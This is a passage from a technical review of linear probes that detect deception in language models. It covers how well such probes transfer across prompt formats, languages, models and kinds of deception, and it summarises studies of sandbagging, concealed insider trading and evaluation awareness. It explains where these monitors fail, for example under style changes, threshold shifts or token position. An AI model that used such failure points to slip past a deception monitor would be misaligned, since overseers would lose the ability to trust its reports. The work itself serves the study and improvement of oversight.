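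On format A, the probe's AUROC is $\Phi(2.83) \approx 0.998$ and its accuracy is $\Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$. On format B, $w \cdot d_B$ is still 1 and $s$ is still 0.5, so the AUROC is again 0.998. But the baseline shift is 3, so honest responses score around 3 and deceptive ones around 5, and the probe marks practically all responses as deceptive. Its accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}[\Phi(8) + \Phi(-4)]$, or 50%. Moving the threshold to 4 would bring accuracy back to 97.7%.

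If the two means in format B are swapped, so that $d_B = (-1, 0)$, the AUROC becomes $\Phi(-2.83) \approx 0.002$, and the ranking is almost perfectly reversed. Accuracy stays at 50% because all the responses still score above 1, but it would fall to 2.3% with the threshold at 4. Chance accuracy on a new format can therefore occur whether the coding directions are identical or opposite.

### Five versions of format B

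The same toy example can distinguish all five claims. In the table below, format A and its probe stay the same, and only the means of format B change.

| Honest mean in B | Deceptive mean in B | AUROC of A's probe on B | Accuracy of A's probe on B | Strongest claim that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.002 | 50% | 1: decodable in each format |
| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 50% | 2: one joint probe works |
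| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | 0.998 | 50% | 3: the direction carries over |
| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | 0.998 | 97.7% | 4: the threshold carries over too |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.998 | 97.7% | 5: no dependence on format |

Accuracy cannot distinguish the first three rows. Neither accuracy nor AUROC can distinguish the last two rows, because the probe uses only the first coordinate and the formats in the fourth row differ only in the second coordinate.

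### How little a joint probe requires

In the first row, no linear probe can rank both formats correctly, because any $w$ that has a positive product with (1, 0) has a negative product with (−1, 0). Something close to this can happen in real models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a truth probe on plain statements and applied it to negated ones. The AUROC was about 0 in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

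However, a joint probe is impossible only when the two coding directions are exactly opposite. If $d_B$ has any component that is not along $d_A$, some $w$ has a positive dot product with both. In the second row, the coding directions are perpendicular and the probe from format A is useless on format B, but a probe with weights (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.977 on each format, and a single threshold of 1 works for both.

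With thousands of dimensions, this extends to many formats. Suppose that nine formats have mutually perpendicular coding directions, and that $d_f$ is four times the noise in each. A probe trained on one format has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other eight. A probe that adds up all nine directions has a third of the original signal-to-noise ratio on every format, which still gives an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt{2} \times 4/3) \approx 0.97$. Claim 2 can therefore hold even if the formats' coding directions have nothing in common.

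In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of true and false statement and a set of sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on the statements reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on every one, and the researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists despite the poor transfer between pairs of data sets. The joint probe's performance establishes claim 2, but it does not establish that the data sets share a common component, because the probe may be a sum of separate directions. The researchers raise this possibility themselves when they discuss why the general direction failed to make the model more truthful.

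### What a transferring probe has in common with the new format

Claim 3 depends on how the probe was fitted as well as on the activations, because directions that work equally well in format A can perform very differently in format B. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other data sets, which differed in the kind of deception as well as in format. Its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.87. Probes trained on the test sets reached 0.87 to 0.95, even though they were restricted to the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

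Yoo and Skapars then searched for a subset of those 100 directions that would help the role-play probe transfer. They used labelled examples from each test set to choose the subset, but still fitted the weights on role-play data alone. With about 15 directions, the AUROC on false reports of insider trading rose from 0.71 to 0.93. With about 14, the AUROC on deliberate underperformance rose from 0.61 to 0.83. These results show that the role-play data were compatible with a direction that transfers, although ordinary fitting produced a different one. The scores don't measure how well a probe would transfer to unfamiliar data, because Yoo and Skapars used the test labels to choose the subsets.

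Conversely, a probe can transfer between coding directions that are far from parallel. Let $d_A = (1, 0)$ and $d_B = (1, 3)$, with the same noise as before. The cosine between them is only 0.32. But the probe (1, 0) has $w \cdot d_B = 1$, so its AUROC on format B is 0.998, the same as on format A. It uses only the component that the formats share. In the opposite direction, a probe with weights (1, 3) has an AUROC of only 0.81 on format A, because it also picks up noise from the second axis, where format A has no signal. A single successful transfer therefore requires only that $d_B$ has a large enough component along the probe. Testing transfer both ways, as Nyoma did with lies from a role-play prompt and a bluffing game, is more informative.

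Claim 3 can also hold to different degrees. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trains truth probes on affirmative statements, tests them on negated statements about the same facts, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. By that standard, a probe whose signal $w \cdot d_B$ is a tenth of the noise $s$ succeeds, with an AUROC of 0.56. With enough examples to exclude chance, such a score can show that two formats share something, but most of the separation within format B would lie along other directions.

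### When only the threshold fails

The third row of the table has the same coding direction in both formats and a large baseline shift. If claim 3 is at issue, a researcher can correct for the shift by setting a new threshold for format B, or avoid the problem by reporting AUROC. Setting the threshold at the average score in format B needs no labels but works only if the classes are balanced. If nine in ten responses are honest, the average lies close to the honest mean and the new threshold is too low.

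Another option is to subtract each probe's median score on a control set of honest, everyday instructions and responses, as Natarajan and colleagues do. This puts different probes on a comparable scale. But it subtracts the same number from a probe's scores on every test set, so it cannot remove a baseline shift between two test formats. Removing that shift would require honest control responses in each format.

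A probe's measured performance can depend on how its threshold is set, even when the prompt format stays the same. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce a published deception probe that averages its score over the tokens of a response. They matched the reported performance only when they set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, as the released code did, instead of from the averages for whole responses. A drop in accuracy on a new format can therefore result from how the threshold was set and have little to do with how the model represents deception.

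The proportion of deceptive responses can matter too, depending on the measure. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) tested a fake-news classifier, which reads words instead of activations, on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of fake articles it catches with the share of flagged articles that are fake, fell sharply. Restoring the original proportion of fake articles recovered most of the loss, and a poorly placed threshold explained a substantial part of the rest. The classifier's ranking of articles also worsened, but much less. Its average precision, which needs no threshold, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475.

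### Abstraction with the format still present

In the fourth row of the table, the honest and deceptive means in format B are (0, 4) and (2, 4). The deception probe works equally well on both formats with the same threshold, but a probe that reads the second coordinate can identify the format almost without error, since the formats are 4 apart and the noise is 0.5. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) states the general principle that moving an activation perpendicular to $w$ leaves the probe's score unchanged. A format can thus change the activations substantially without changing the deception score.

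The four means in this example form a rectangle, the arrangement Bernardi and colleagues use to explain how two variables can be abstract at once. Deception generalises across formats, and format generalises across honest and deceptive responses. Abstraction in the CCGP sense therefore does not require claim 5 or the absence of format from the activations. It is closest to claim 4, because a baseline shift along the probe lowers CCGP. With format B as in the third row, the four means form a parallelogram and CCGP is 0.5.

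Claim 5 is also implausible for most activations in a language model. If the prompt is a quiz sheet with a box for the answer, the model needs to keep track of that layout to write in the box. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) suggests how strongly activations can reflect format. A probe distinguished types of reasoning task with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed from the activations whatever they could predict from the source of the task, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The activations may still have held information about reasoning, because if each type of task came from its own source, removing what the source predicts would also remove any real difference between the types.

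Part of an activation can come close to satisfying claim 5 even when the whole does not. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) separates activations into a small subspace that represents the task and a remainder. It measures clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when points with the same label form tight, well-separated groups and near 0 when the groups overlap. Within the subspace, the score was 0.411 for task and −0.007 for format, while the remainder kept more of the format structure. A linear probe might still recover the format from the subspace, since probes can sometimes separate groups that don't form distinct clusters.

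*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) sets a stricter standard for abstraction, counting a representation as abstract only if all input formats share it. It reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the representations of a concept such as "antonym" were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and infers that no abstract representation is linearly accessible in a format-invariant way. But a low cosine between whole representations would not be enough to show this, because each one includes a format offset. In the fourth row of the table, the deceptive means (2, 0) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 0.45. Moving format B further up the second axis would bring the cosine arbitrarily close to 0 without changing the coding direction or the probe's accuracy. To test claim 3, a researcher has to take the difference between conditions within each format and compare those differences across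 formats.

### Why the ordinary cosine can mislead

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine between their weight vectors, without running either on new data. The ordinary cosine counts every axis of the activation space equally, but if activations hardly vary along an axis, even a large weight on it has little effect on the probe's scores.

Suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, and that the two axes are uncorrelated. Let the probes be $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$. Their cosine is

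$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 10 \times (-10)}{101} = -0.98,$$

which suggests that they are almost exactly opposed. Yet the first axis contributes variation of size 10 to each score, and the second contributes variation of size 1. The two probes give nearly the same scores, with a correlation of +0.98. If we change the sign of the first weight in $w_B$ instead of the second, the ordinary cosine becomes +0.98 and the correlation becomes −0.98.

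The remedy is to use that correlation as the measure of similarity. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data, with honest and deceptive examples taken together. The covariance between the scores $w_A \cdot x$ and $w_B \cdot x$ is $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$, and the variances are $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A$ and $w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

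$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

This is the covariance-adjusted cosine, which both papers by Ying and coauthors call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It equals the ordinary cosine after a change of coordinates that makes the activations vary equally in every direction. Rescaling each axis separately would be enough in the example, but not in a real model, where the entries of an activation are correlated.

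This matters for language models. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 entries, but Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that their data effectively varied along fewer than 200 dimensions. The ordinary cosine was close to 0 for most pairs of probes, including a pair with excellent transfer, from statements true by definition to empirical ones (AUROC 0.99), and a pair with weak transfer, from sycophantic lies to definitions (0.60). The adjusted cosine distinguished such pairs much better. Poulis and colleagues also found almost perpendicular probes when they presented the same simple facts in two formats, as bare statements and after a question asking whether they were correct. A near-zero cosine alone should not count as evidence that the two formats use unrelated directions.

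### From the adjusted cosine to AUROC

The adjusted cosine can be related to the earlier formula for AUROC. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance within a class in format B, averaged over the two classes. The best linear probe for format B, called the Fisher discriminant, has weights

$$w_B = \Sigma_W^{-1} d_B .$$

Unlike the mean difference, it gives less weight to noisy directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a range of directions between the two for truthfulness and sentiment, and finds that the best directions for detecting a concept lie further from the mean difference than the best ones for changing the model's output.

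Let $r = w_A \cdot d_B / s$ be the signal-to-noise ratio of format A's probe on format B, and let $R = \sqrt{d_B^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} d_B}$ be the highest ratio that any linear probe can reach there. With balanced classes, the total covariance is the covariance within classes plus the part due to the difference between them:

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_W + d_B d_B^\top .$$

If we scale $w_A$ so that $s = 1$, the three terms of the adjusted cosine become

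$$w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B = r(1 + R^2), \qquad w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A = 1 + r^2, \qquad w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B = R^2(1 + R^2),$$

and therefore

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{r}{R}\sqrt{\frac{1 + R^2}{1 + r^2}} .$$

When $R$ is large, the adjusted cosine is close to $r/\sqrt{1 + r^2}$. The AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,r)$, so both quantities rise with $r$ and then level off. For $r = 0.5$, 1 and 2, the adjusted cosine is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89, and the AUROC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.998. The two curves have such similar shapes that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, which is the main result of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte.

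The relationship weakens if $w_B$ is a difference of means instead of a Fisher discriminant or a logistic regression, if the classes are very unbalanced, or if $R$ is small. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimate that $R$ was above 10 in all their data sets, but overfitting probably inflates these estimates. Their role-play set has 371 examples, far fewer than the number of entries in an activation, so the classes appear to differ with almost no noise along many directions.

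Coding directions are differences between activations rather than probe weights, so comparing them requires the inverse of $\Sigma_W$. If the noise has the same covariance in both formats, substituting $w_A = \Sigma_W^{-1} d_A$ and $w_B = \Sigma_W^{-1} d_B$ into $w_A^\top \Sigma_W\, w_B$ gives $d_A^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} d_B$. The parallelism score omits this correction, so a large difference along a noisy axis can dominate the score while contributing little to a good probe.

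The adjusted cosine also has two limits as a test of invariance. Fitting $w_B$ requires labelled examples from format B, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly. The adjusted cosine does not measure the baseline shift either, because a covariance ignores the mean. In the worked example, it equals 1 even though the same probe, with its threshold unchanged, is 97.7% accurate on one format and 50% accurate on the other.

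## The same lie in a different format

To test claims 3 and 4 for deception, an experimenter needs the same lies in several formats, with honest answers in each. Most published experiments change something else along with the format, or measure something close to deception instead.

### A grid of four formats

Suppose we write an honest and a deceptive instruction in each of four formats and use both with the same list of facts:

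| Format | Honest condition | Deceptive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Answer correctly: what is the capital of Australia? | Answer falsely: what is the capital of Australia? |
| Quiz sheet | QUIZ SHEET. Item 1: capital of Australia. Write the correct answer in the box. | QUIZ SHEET. Item 1: capital of Australia. Write an incorrect answer in the box. |
| Email | Hi, could you send me the right answer to this one? Capital of Australia. Thanks! | Hi, could you send me a wrong answer to this one? Capital of Australia. Thanks! |
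| German | Antworte richtig: Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien? | Antworte falsch: Was ist die Hauptstadt von Australien? |

The procedure of Bernardi and colleagues would hold out one honest and one deceptive condition at a time, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 splits. In only four of these do the two held-out conditions share a format. In the other 12, format partly predicts the label in the training data, as with the diagonal choices in the square. To measure transfer to a new format, we have to hold out whole formats:

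| Formats in training | Splits | Formats to test in each split | Transfer scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

That makes 14 splits and 28 scores. The 12 scores from single-format training cover every pair of formats in both directions. Training on three formats may let the probe average out what is peculiar to each. If the formats have perpendicular coding directions, such a probe does well on its three training formats but scores 0.5 on the fourth, so only its success on the fourth is evidence for claim 3. The experimenter should publish the individual scores as well as the average for each type, since an average can hide one reversed format.

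The facts must also differ between training and test. If "Sydney" is the lie and "Canberra" the honest answer in all four formats, a probe can transfer perfectly by distinguishing the two names.

Experimenters should choose the layer, token position and threshold using only the training formats. A model with 32 layers offers 32 chances of a good score, so picking the layer that scores best on the held-out format is in effect training on that format. The token position also needs a definition that works in every template. Jayabahu notes that "three tokens before the end" picks out different parts of the prompt in Llama and Gemma models, because Llama uses more tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn.

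For comparison, we also need a probe trained and tested within the held-out format. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, and trained a new probe for each alteration. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes for simple statements began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and this fell as the altered text became harder for the model to predict. A transferred probe would have done badly on such text even with the ideal direction. Without the comparison, we could easily mistake this weakness in claim 1 for a failure of claim 3.

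Four is also a small number of formats. If the coding directions were unrelated, each held-out format would have about an even chance of scoring above 0.5, and all four would do so at least one time in sixteen, however many facts we used.

### Five wordings of one instruction

An experiment in the appendix to Jayabahu's paper comes closest to this grid. It uses the game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu wrote the instructions in five wordings, each with an honest and a deceptive version, and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to distinguish the two versions at the last token of the prompt. Jayabahu trained each probe on four wordings and tested it on new trials with the fifth.

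Four of the wordings contain an obvious verbal cue, such as "truth" against "falsehood" or "correct" against "wrong". Jayabahu deliberately wrote the fifth without any negative vocabulary, so that only the required answers distinguish its two versions. The AUROCs on held-out wordings were:

| Held-out wording | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
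| Lowest of the four with a cue | 0.969 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| The one without a cue | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |
| Mean of all five | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.962 |

At layer 8, the mean of 0.875 looks good, but the probe was useless on the only wording that tested more than vocabulary. At layers 24 and 32, the probe worked on every wording. Whether the model appears to represent deception independently of format therefore depends on which layer the experimenter probes.

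Jayabahu suspected that the early layers reflect the verbal cue, and predicted in advance how probes trained on a single wording would transfer. The prediction held on average at layer 8, where the mean AUROC was 0.948 between wordings with a cue and 0.497 when probes trained on those wordings were tested on the one without. Probes trained on the wording without a cue gave erratic results on the others, with one AUROC as low as 0.053. On a finer grid of layers, all 20 ordered pairs of wordings scored at least 0.962 at layer 20. The wording without a cue was also the hardest to transfer to, on average, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

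These probes detect the deceptive instruction, which is not quite the same as detecting a lie. The model sometimes disobeyed and told the rival the truth, so Jayabahu could check whether the probes scored lies above truthful answers given under the same deceptive instruction. The model disobeyed often enough for this check under only two of the five held-out wordings. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. At least in the later layers, the representation of the instruction was stable across wordings, but the probes did not consistently track whether the model was about to lie.

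Jayabahu also tested a probe for the true bit on new templates. In this version of the game, the prompt never states the bit, so the model has to work it out by comparing two quantities. At layer 28, a probe fitted on two templates reached an AUROC of 0.984 on two others, compared with 1.000 on new trials of its own templates. The gap between these scores was 0.285 at layer 20. Here too, transfer improved between the middle and later layers, although the gap widened again to 0.069 by the last layer.

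### Role-play, bluffing and other languages

The perfect transfer between topics that Nyoma found could have come from the fiction-game prompt alone. As a stricter test, Nyoma added a bluffing game, in which the model has to invent its own lie and make the user believe it. Nyoma then trained probes on lies from one kind of prompt and tested them on lies from the other, both within a model and between models.

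Probes don't ordinarily transfer between models, because the activations can have different numbers of entries and the axes are unrelated. Nyoma used a method called relative representations to get around this. Every model reads the same 48 neutral prompts, called anchors, and each activation $x$ is replaced by its cosines with the 48 anchor activations:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(x, a_1),\ \cos(x, a_2),\ \dots,\ \cos(x, a_{48})\big).$$

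Suppose a toy model has two anchors, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation at (3, 4). The activation's relative code, made up of its cosines with the two anchors, is (0.6, 0.8). If another model has the same arrangement turned by 90 degrees, its anchors lie at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and its activation at (−4, 3), which again gives (0.6, 0.8). The codes match because cosines depend only on angles. In real models, the codes match only as closely as the two arrangements do. If the prompt format changes an activation's angles to the anchors, it also changes the code, so the method makes models comparable without removing the effects of format.

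Nyoma took activations from a layer about 65% of the way through each model, standardised the codes within each model and trained a logistic regression. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). The tests across models used 24 facts, and the language test used capital cities with Qwen alone.

| Difference between training and test | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
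| Model family | 0.933 |
| Role-play or bluffing game | 0.873 |
| Both of these | 0.821 |
| Language (English to Russian, Chinese, Spanish or German) | 1.000 |

A probe that detected only the wording of the fiction-game prompt should not reach 0.873 on the bluffing game, so the probe detects something the two conditions share. That may not be deception, since both prompts also propose a game. The conditions differ in the kind of deception as well as the format, because the bluffing game gives the model a goal and lets it choose the lie.

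The evidence for a universal geometry of deception is thin. Nyoma ran 18 tests between role-play and bluffing (three training models, three test models and two directions), and reports in one place that 16 were statistically significant and in another that all but one were. This discrepancy hardly affects the average, but individual scores are uncertain because the tests used few facts. With 24 lies and 24 honest answers, an AUROC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.06.

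The perfect scores across languages are less informative than they look, because the lie and honest prompts differed in more than honesty. The lie prompts averaged 73 tokens and the honest ones 43. If translation preserves that difference, a probe that detects it will work in every language. Nyoma added neutral filler to the honest prompts until they matched the lie prompts in length, and the scores stayed at 1.000.

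The same control gave mixed results across model families. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but several pairings with Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma found that the filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's codes but did not resolve the matter.

The way Nyoma added the filler may be responsible. Only the honest prompts received it, so length no longer predicted the label, but the presence of filler did. If $\delta$ and $\tau$ are again the shifts from deception and from the lie prompt's template, and $\varphi$ is the shift from the filler, the difference between the deceptive and honest means is

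$$\delta + \tau - \varphi .$$

If $\varphi$ has a larger component along the probe than $\delta + \tau$, honest answers score above lies and the AUROC falls below 0.5. We would expect a strong filler effect in Phi-3 to produce an AUROC near 0, and we could learn little from that score about whether Phi-3 represents deception in the same way as Qwen. Writing both the honest and the deceptive prompts in a short version and a version with filler would avoid this problem.

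### A lie earlier in the conversation

Length matters in another way if the extra text comes after the lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, built conversations from 5,202 true and false statements on six topics. They wrote the assistant's replies themselves, so "lie" here means only a false statement. Three short formats ended with the true or false reply, and three longer ones continued with unrelated small talk. They also made a second version of each format, adding a fixed closing phrase that asked the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie.

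They read the activations at the last token of each conversation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Before training the probes, they subtracted the mean activation for each combination of format and topic. This removes the baseline shift, so the experiment tests only whether the direction carries over. They held out topics as well as formats, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising particular facts.

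Probes trained on plain statements transferred well to the short conversations and poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead of plain statements didn't help with the longer ones. Adding the closing phrase to every conversation, in both training and testing, greatly improved transfer from short to long but slightly worsened transfer between some of the short formats.

Attention in these models carries information only forward, which helps to explain the failure. Adding text to the end of a conversation leaves all the earlier activations unchanged, including the one at the end of the false reply. A probe that read that activation would perform equally well whether the conversation stopped there or turned to small talk, provided the experimenter centred the data in the same way. The direction that failed to transfer was read at the last token, which now belonged to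 the small talk.

For the same reason, the closing phrase can't have restored anything at the earlier tokens. The earlier activations must already have contained the information the last token needed to reflect whether the reply was true or false. The phrase may have caused attention to carry forward a judgement the model had already made, or caused the model to judge the statement anew, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. But it shows that a probe can fail at the last token even when the conversation's activations, taken together, contain enough information to identify the falsehood.

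Part of the improvement was unrelated to truth. When Ichmoukhamedov and Martens ended each conversation with an instruction to count letters, transfer was worse than with the phrase about lies but still better than with no closing phrase. Ending every conversation with the same words makes the last token more comparable across formats.

Probes for other concepts have a similar weakness. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect when a model is being misused for cyberattacks. They found that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long, and had to design new ones that could handle the change.

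### Averaging over tokens

Averaging the activations over a whole response avoids relying on the last token, but the average depends on format in a different way. If a lie shifts the activations by $\delta$ at 5 tokens of a 100-token response, it shifts the average by only $\delta/20$, whereas a template that shifts them by $\delta$ at all 100 tokens shifts the average by $\delta$. Two formats with the same lie can therefore produce very different averages just because one surrounds the lie with more text.

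A 2026 replication shows how much this choice can matter. It took the role-play and underperformance data released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and ran the supplied responses through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It trained probes on 287 role-play examples and tested them on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions, some deliberately wrong. Each answer appeared once in its original form and once as a fixed sentence that stated only the selected option.

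| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

Averaging over the whole response suggests that a standard format improves transfer, but averaging over only the last four tokens suggests that it worsens it. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), so noise in the test examples is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the fixed sentence also removed the reasoning in the original response, and the move from role-play to underperformance changed the kind of deception. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the poor transfer was due to format.

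Moving a probe by a few tokens can reverse its result, even on the same prompt. In a Llama-3.1-8B model that Jayabahu had trained to deceive rivals, a truth probe ranked the trials correctly three tokens before the end of the prompt but in reverse at the last token. A reversal between two formats could therefore come from applying the probe at slightly different positions.

### Changing only the template

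Poulis and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving the model the same statements with and without a question about their correctness. The bare statements end in a full stop and the question template ends in a colon, so they also tested a version of the template ending in a full stop. The results were consistent across the two endings in the layers where truth became decodable.

The effect of the question depended on what the model had to judge. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on bare statements about cities lost much of their accuracy at particular layers when the question was present. The loss was large throughout for statements that required counting, while probes for arithmetic transferred better. Templates that all asked for a judgement had closely aligned directions even though their wording differed. This suggests that the wording of a request matters less than whether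 it asks the model to assess the statement. Similarly, the phrase about lies helped Ichmoukhamedov and Martens more than the phrase about counting letters. Experimenters studying deception should therefore check whether a new format also gives the model a new task.

The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions may matter more than the wording around them, because it determines the contrast the probe learns from. Natarajan and colleagues varied this contrast by using different pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts. One of their requests was for 34 pairs that differed in length and framing, without naming a type of deception. According to Jayabahu, they scored about 2,000 probes on the same validation data and attributed 70.6% of the variance in AUROC to the choice of pair.

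A more tightly controlled study concerns evaluation awareness, or whether a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs and put identical task text inside each. Two probe directions built from the same pair but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37 when Noël averaged over the prompt's tokens and 0.35 at the last token.

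The ordinary cosine between two probes can understate how similarly they behave, but Noël's scores also changed with the wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its evaluation-awareness score ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on the pair of wordings. Adding tasks would hardly make comparisons between models more reliable. Noël estimates that their reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, would reach only 0.021 with one wording and unlimited tasks, but 0.541 with unlimited wordings. If deception probes behave in the same way, an experiment with ten formats and a hundred facts will be much more informative than one with two formats and thousands of facts.

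Training on more than one format can also change which feature a probe uses. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used prompts covering all four combinations of purpose (test or ordinary use) and format (exam-style or conversational), and matched prompt lengths in the main training contrast. A probe trained only on exam-style tests and ordinary conversations classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in exam style. A probe trained on all four combinations made this error on 7.2% of them.

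That result supports only claim 2, because the retrained probe's training data included both formats. It doesn't show whether the probe would work on a third. The conversational "tests" also came from a separate data set of dialogues, and the probe may have learned to recognise that data set.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on held-out styles, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar tried eight changes of style. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary data but collapsed when the style changed. When the training data included several styles, the mean AUROC on styles absent from training rose to between 0.979 and 0.983.

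A direction that worked across styles existed, but examples in a single style could not distinguish it from the many others that separated the same data. The collapse after ordinary training therefore did not mean that the new styles lacked a usable deception signal, or that their signal was unrelated to the one in the training data. An experimenter who finds no transfer after training on one format should repeat the test with several training formats before concluding that the model represents deception along different directions in different formats.

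## Different kinds of deception

In most published transfer tests, researchers train a probe on one data set of deceptive responses and test it on another in which the method of deception, the reason for it and the wording of the prompt all differ. Some researchers conclude from such tests that language models have one general direction for dishonesty, while others conclude that the models represent different kinds of deception separately.

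### Two changes at once

Testing a new kind of deception requires a new prompt, and sometimes a whole scenario. To get a model to conceal insider trading, for example, a researcher has to supply a company, a tip, a trade and a manager who asks about it. Researchers also tend to reuse whole data sets, so their tests include differences in length, template and subject matter that nobody chose for those tests.

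A high AUROC on the new data set means that the probe detects something that persists across both changes. If that is deception, the result is stronger than success on a new format alone. But deceptive scenarios can share other features, such as an assigned role or a harmful subject, and a probe that detects one of these could transfer just as well.

An AUROC near 0.5 has several possible causes. The direction that encodes deception may vary with the kind of deception, or only with the format. Ordinary probe training may have missed a shared direction, as Yoo and Skapars showed for role-play data. The "lies" in the new data set may not contradict anything the model believes. An AUROC well below 0.5 often means that some feature correlated with deception in the training data and with honesty in the test data.

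An experimenter can separate the effect of format from the effect of the kind of deception by using several formats for each kind. Suppose formats A and B contain instructed lies, and formats C and D contain omissions. A probe trained on A reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on B but only 0.70 on C and D, while a probe trained on C reaches 0.95 on D. Both probes transfer well to a new format within the same kind, so the first probe's drop to 0.70 probably reflects the change of kind. If that probe had also scored 0.70 on B, the change of format alone could have explained the whole drop.

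### The case for one direction

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive rather than false statements. They compared two datasets for training probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one, each factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. The other contains honest and deceptive responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic misconduct, including sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading.

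The probe's AUROCs on the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. It caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. We would expect this if following an order to lie and hiding a crime from a manager both shift the activations in a common direction.

The detection rates are weaker evidence for such a direction than the AUROCs. A false report about a trade differs from an ordinary chat response in subject and setting as well as in honesty, so a probe for suspicious scenarios could also have a high detection rate. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) lists deception-related scenarios among the features that probes have detected instead of deception. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves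 cautioned that the probes were not yet robust enough to serve as a defence on their own.

Mahadik and Skapars give a reason to expect a general deception direction. In their view, a language model infers what sort of character would produce the text so far and continues as that character. Deceptive responses in different settings would then come from the same activations, which represent a deceptive character. To find the direction, they had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the mean for the honest characters from the mean for the deceptive ones.

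The resulting direction separated lies from honest responses better than chance on five deception data sets, although the researchers had used no labelled examples from them. Probes also transferred better between most pairs of data sets when their input was reduced to the three directions along which the characters differed most.

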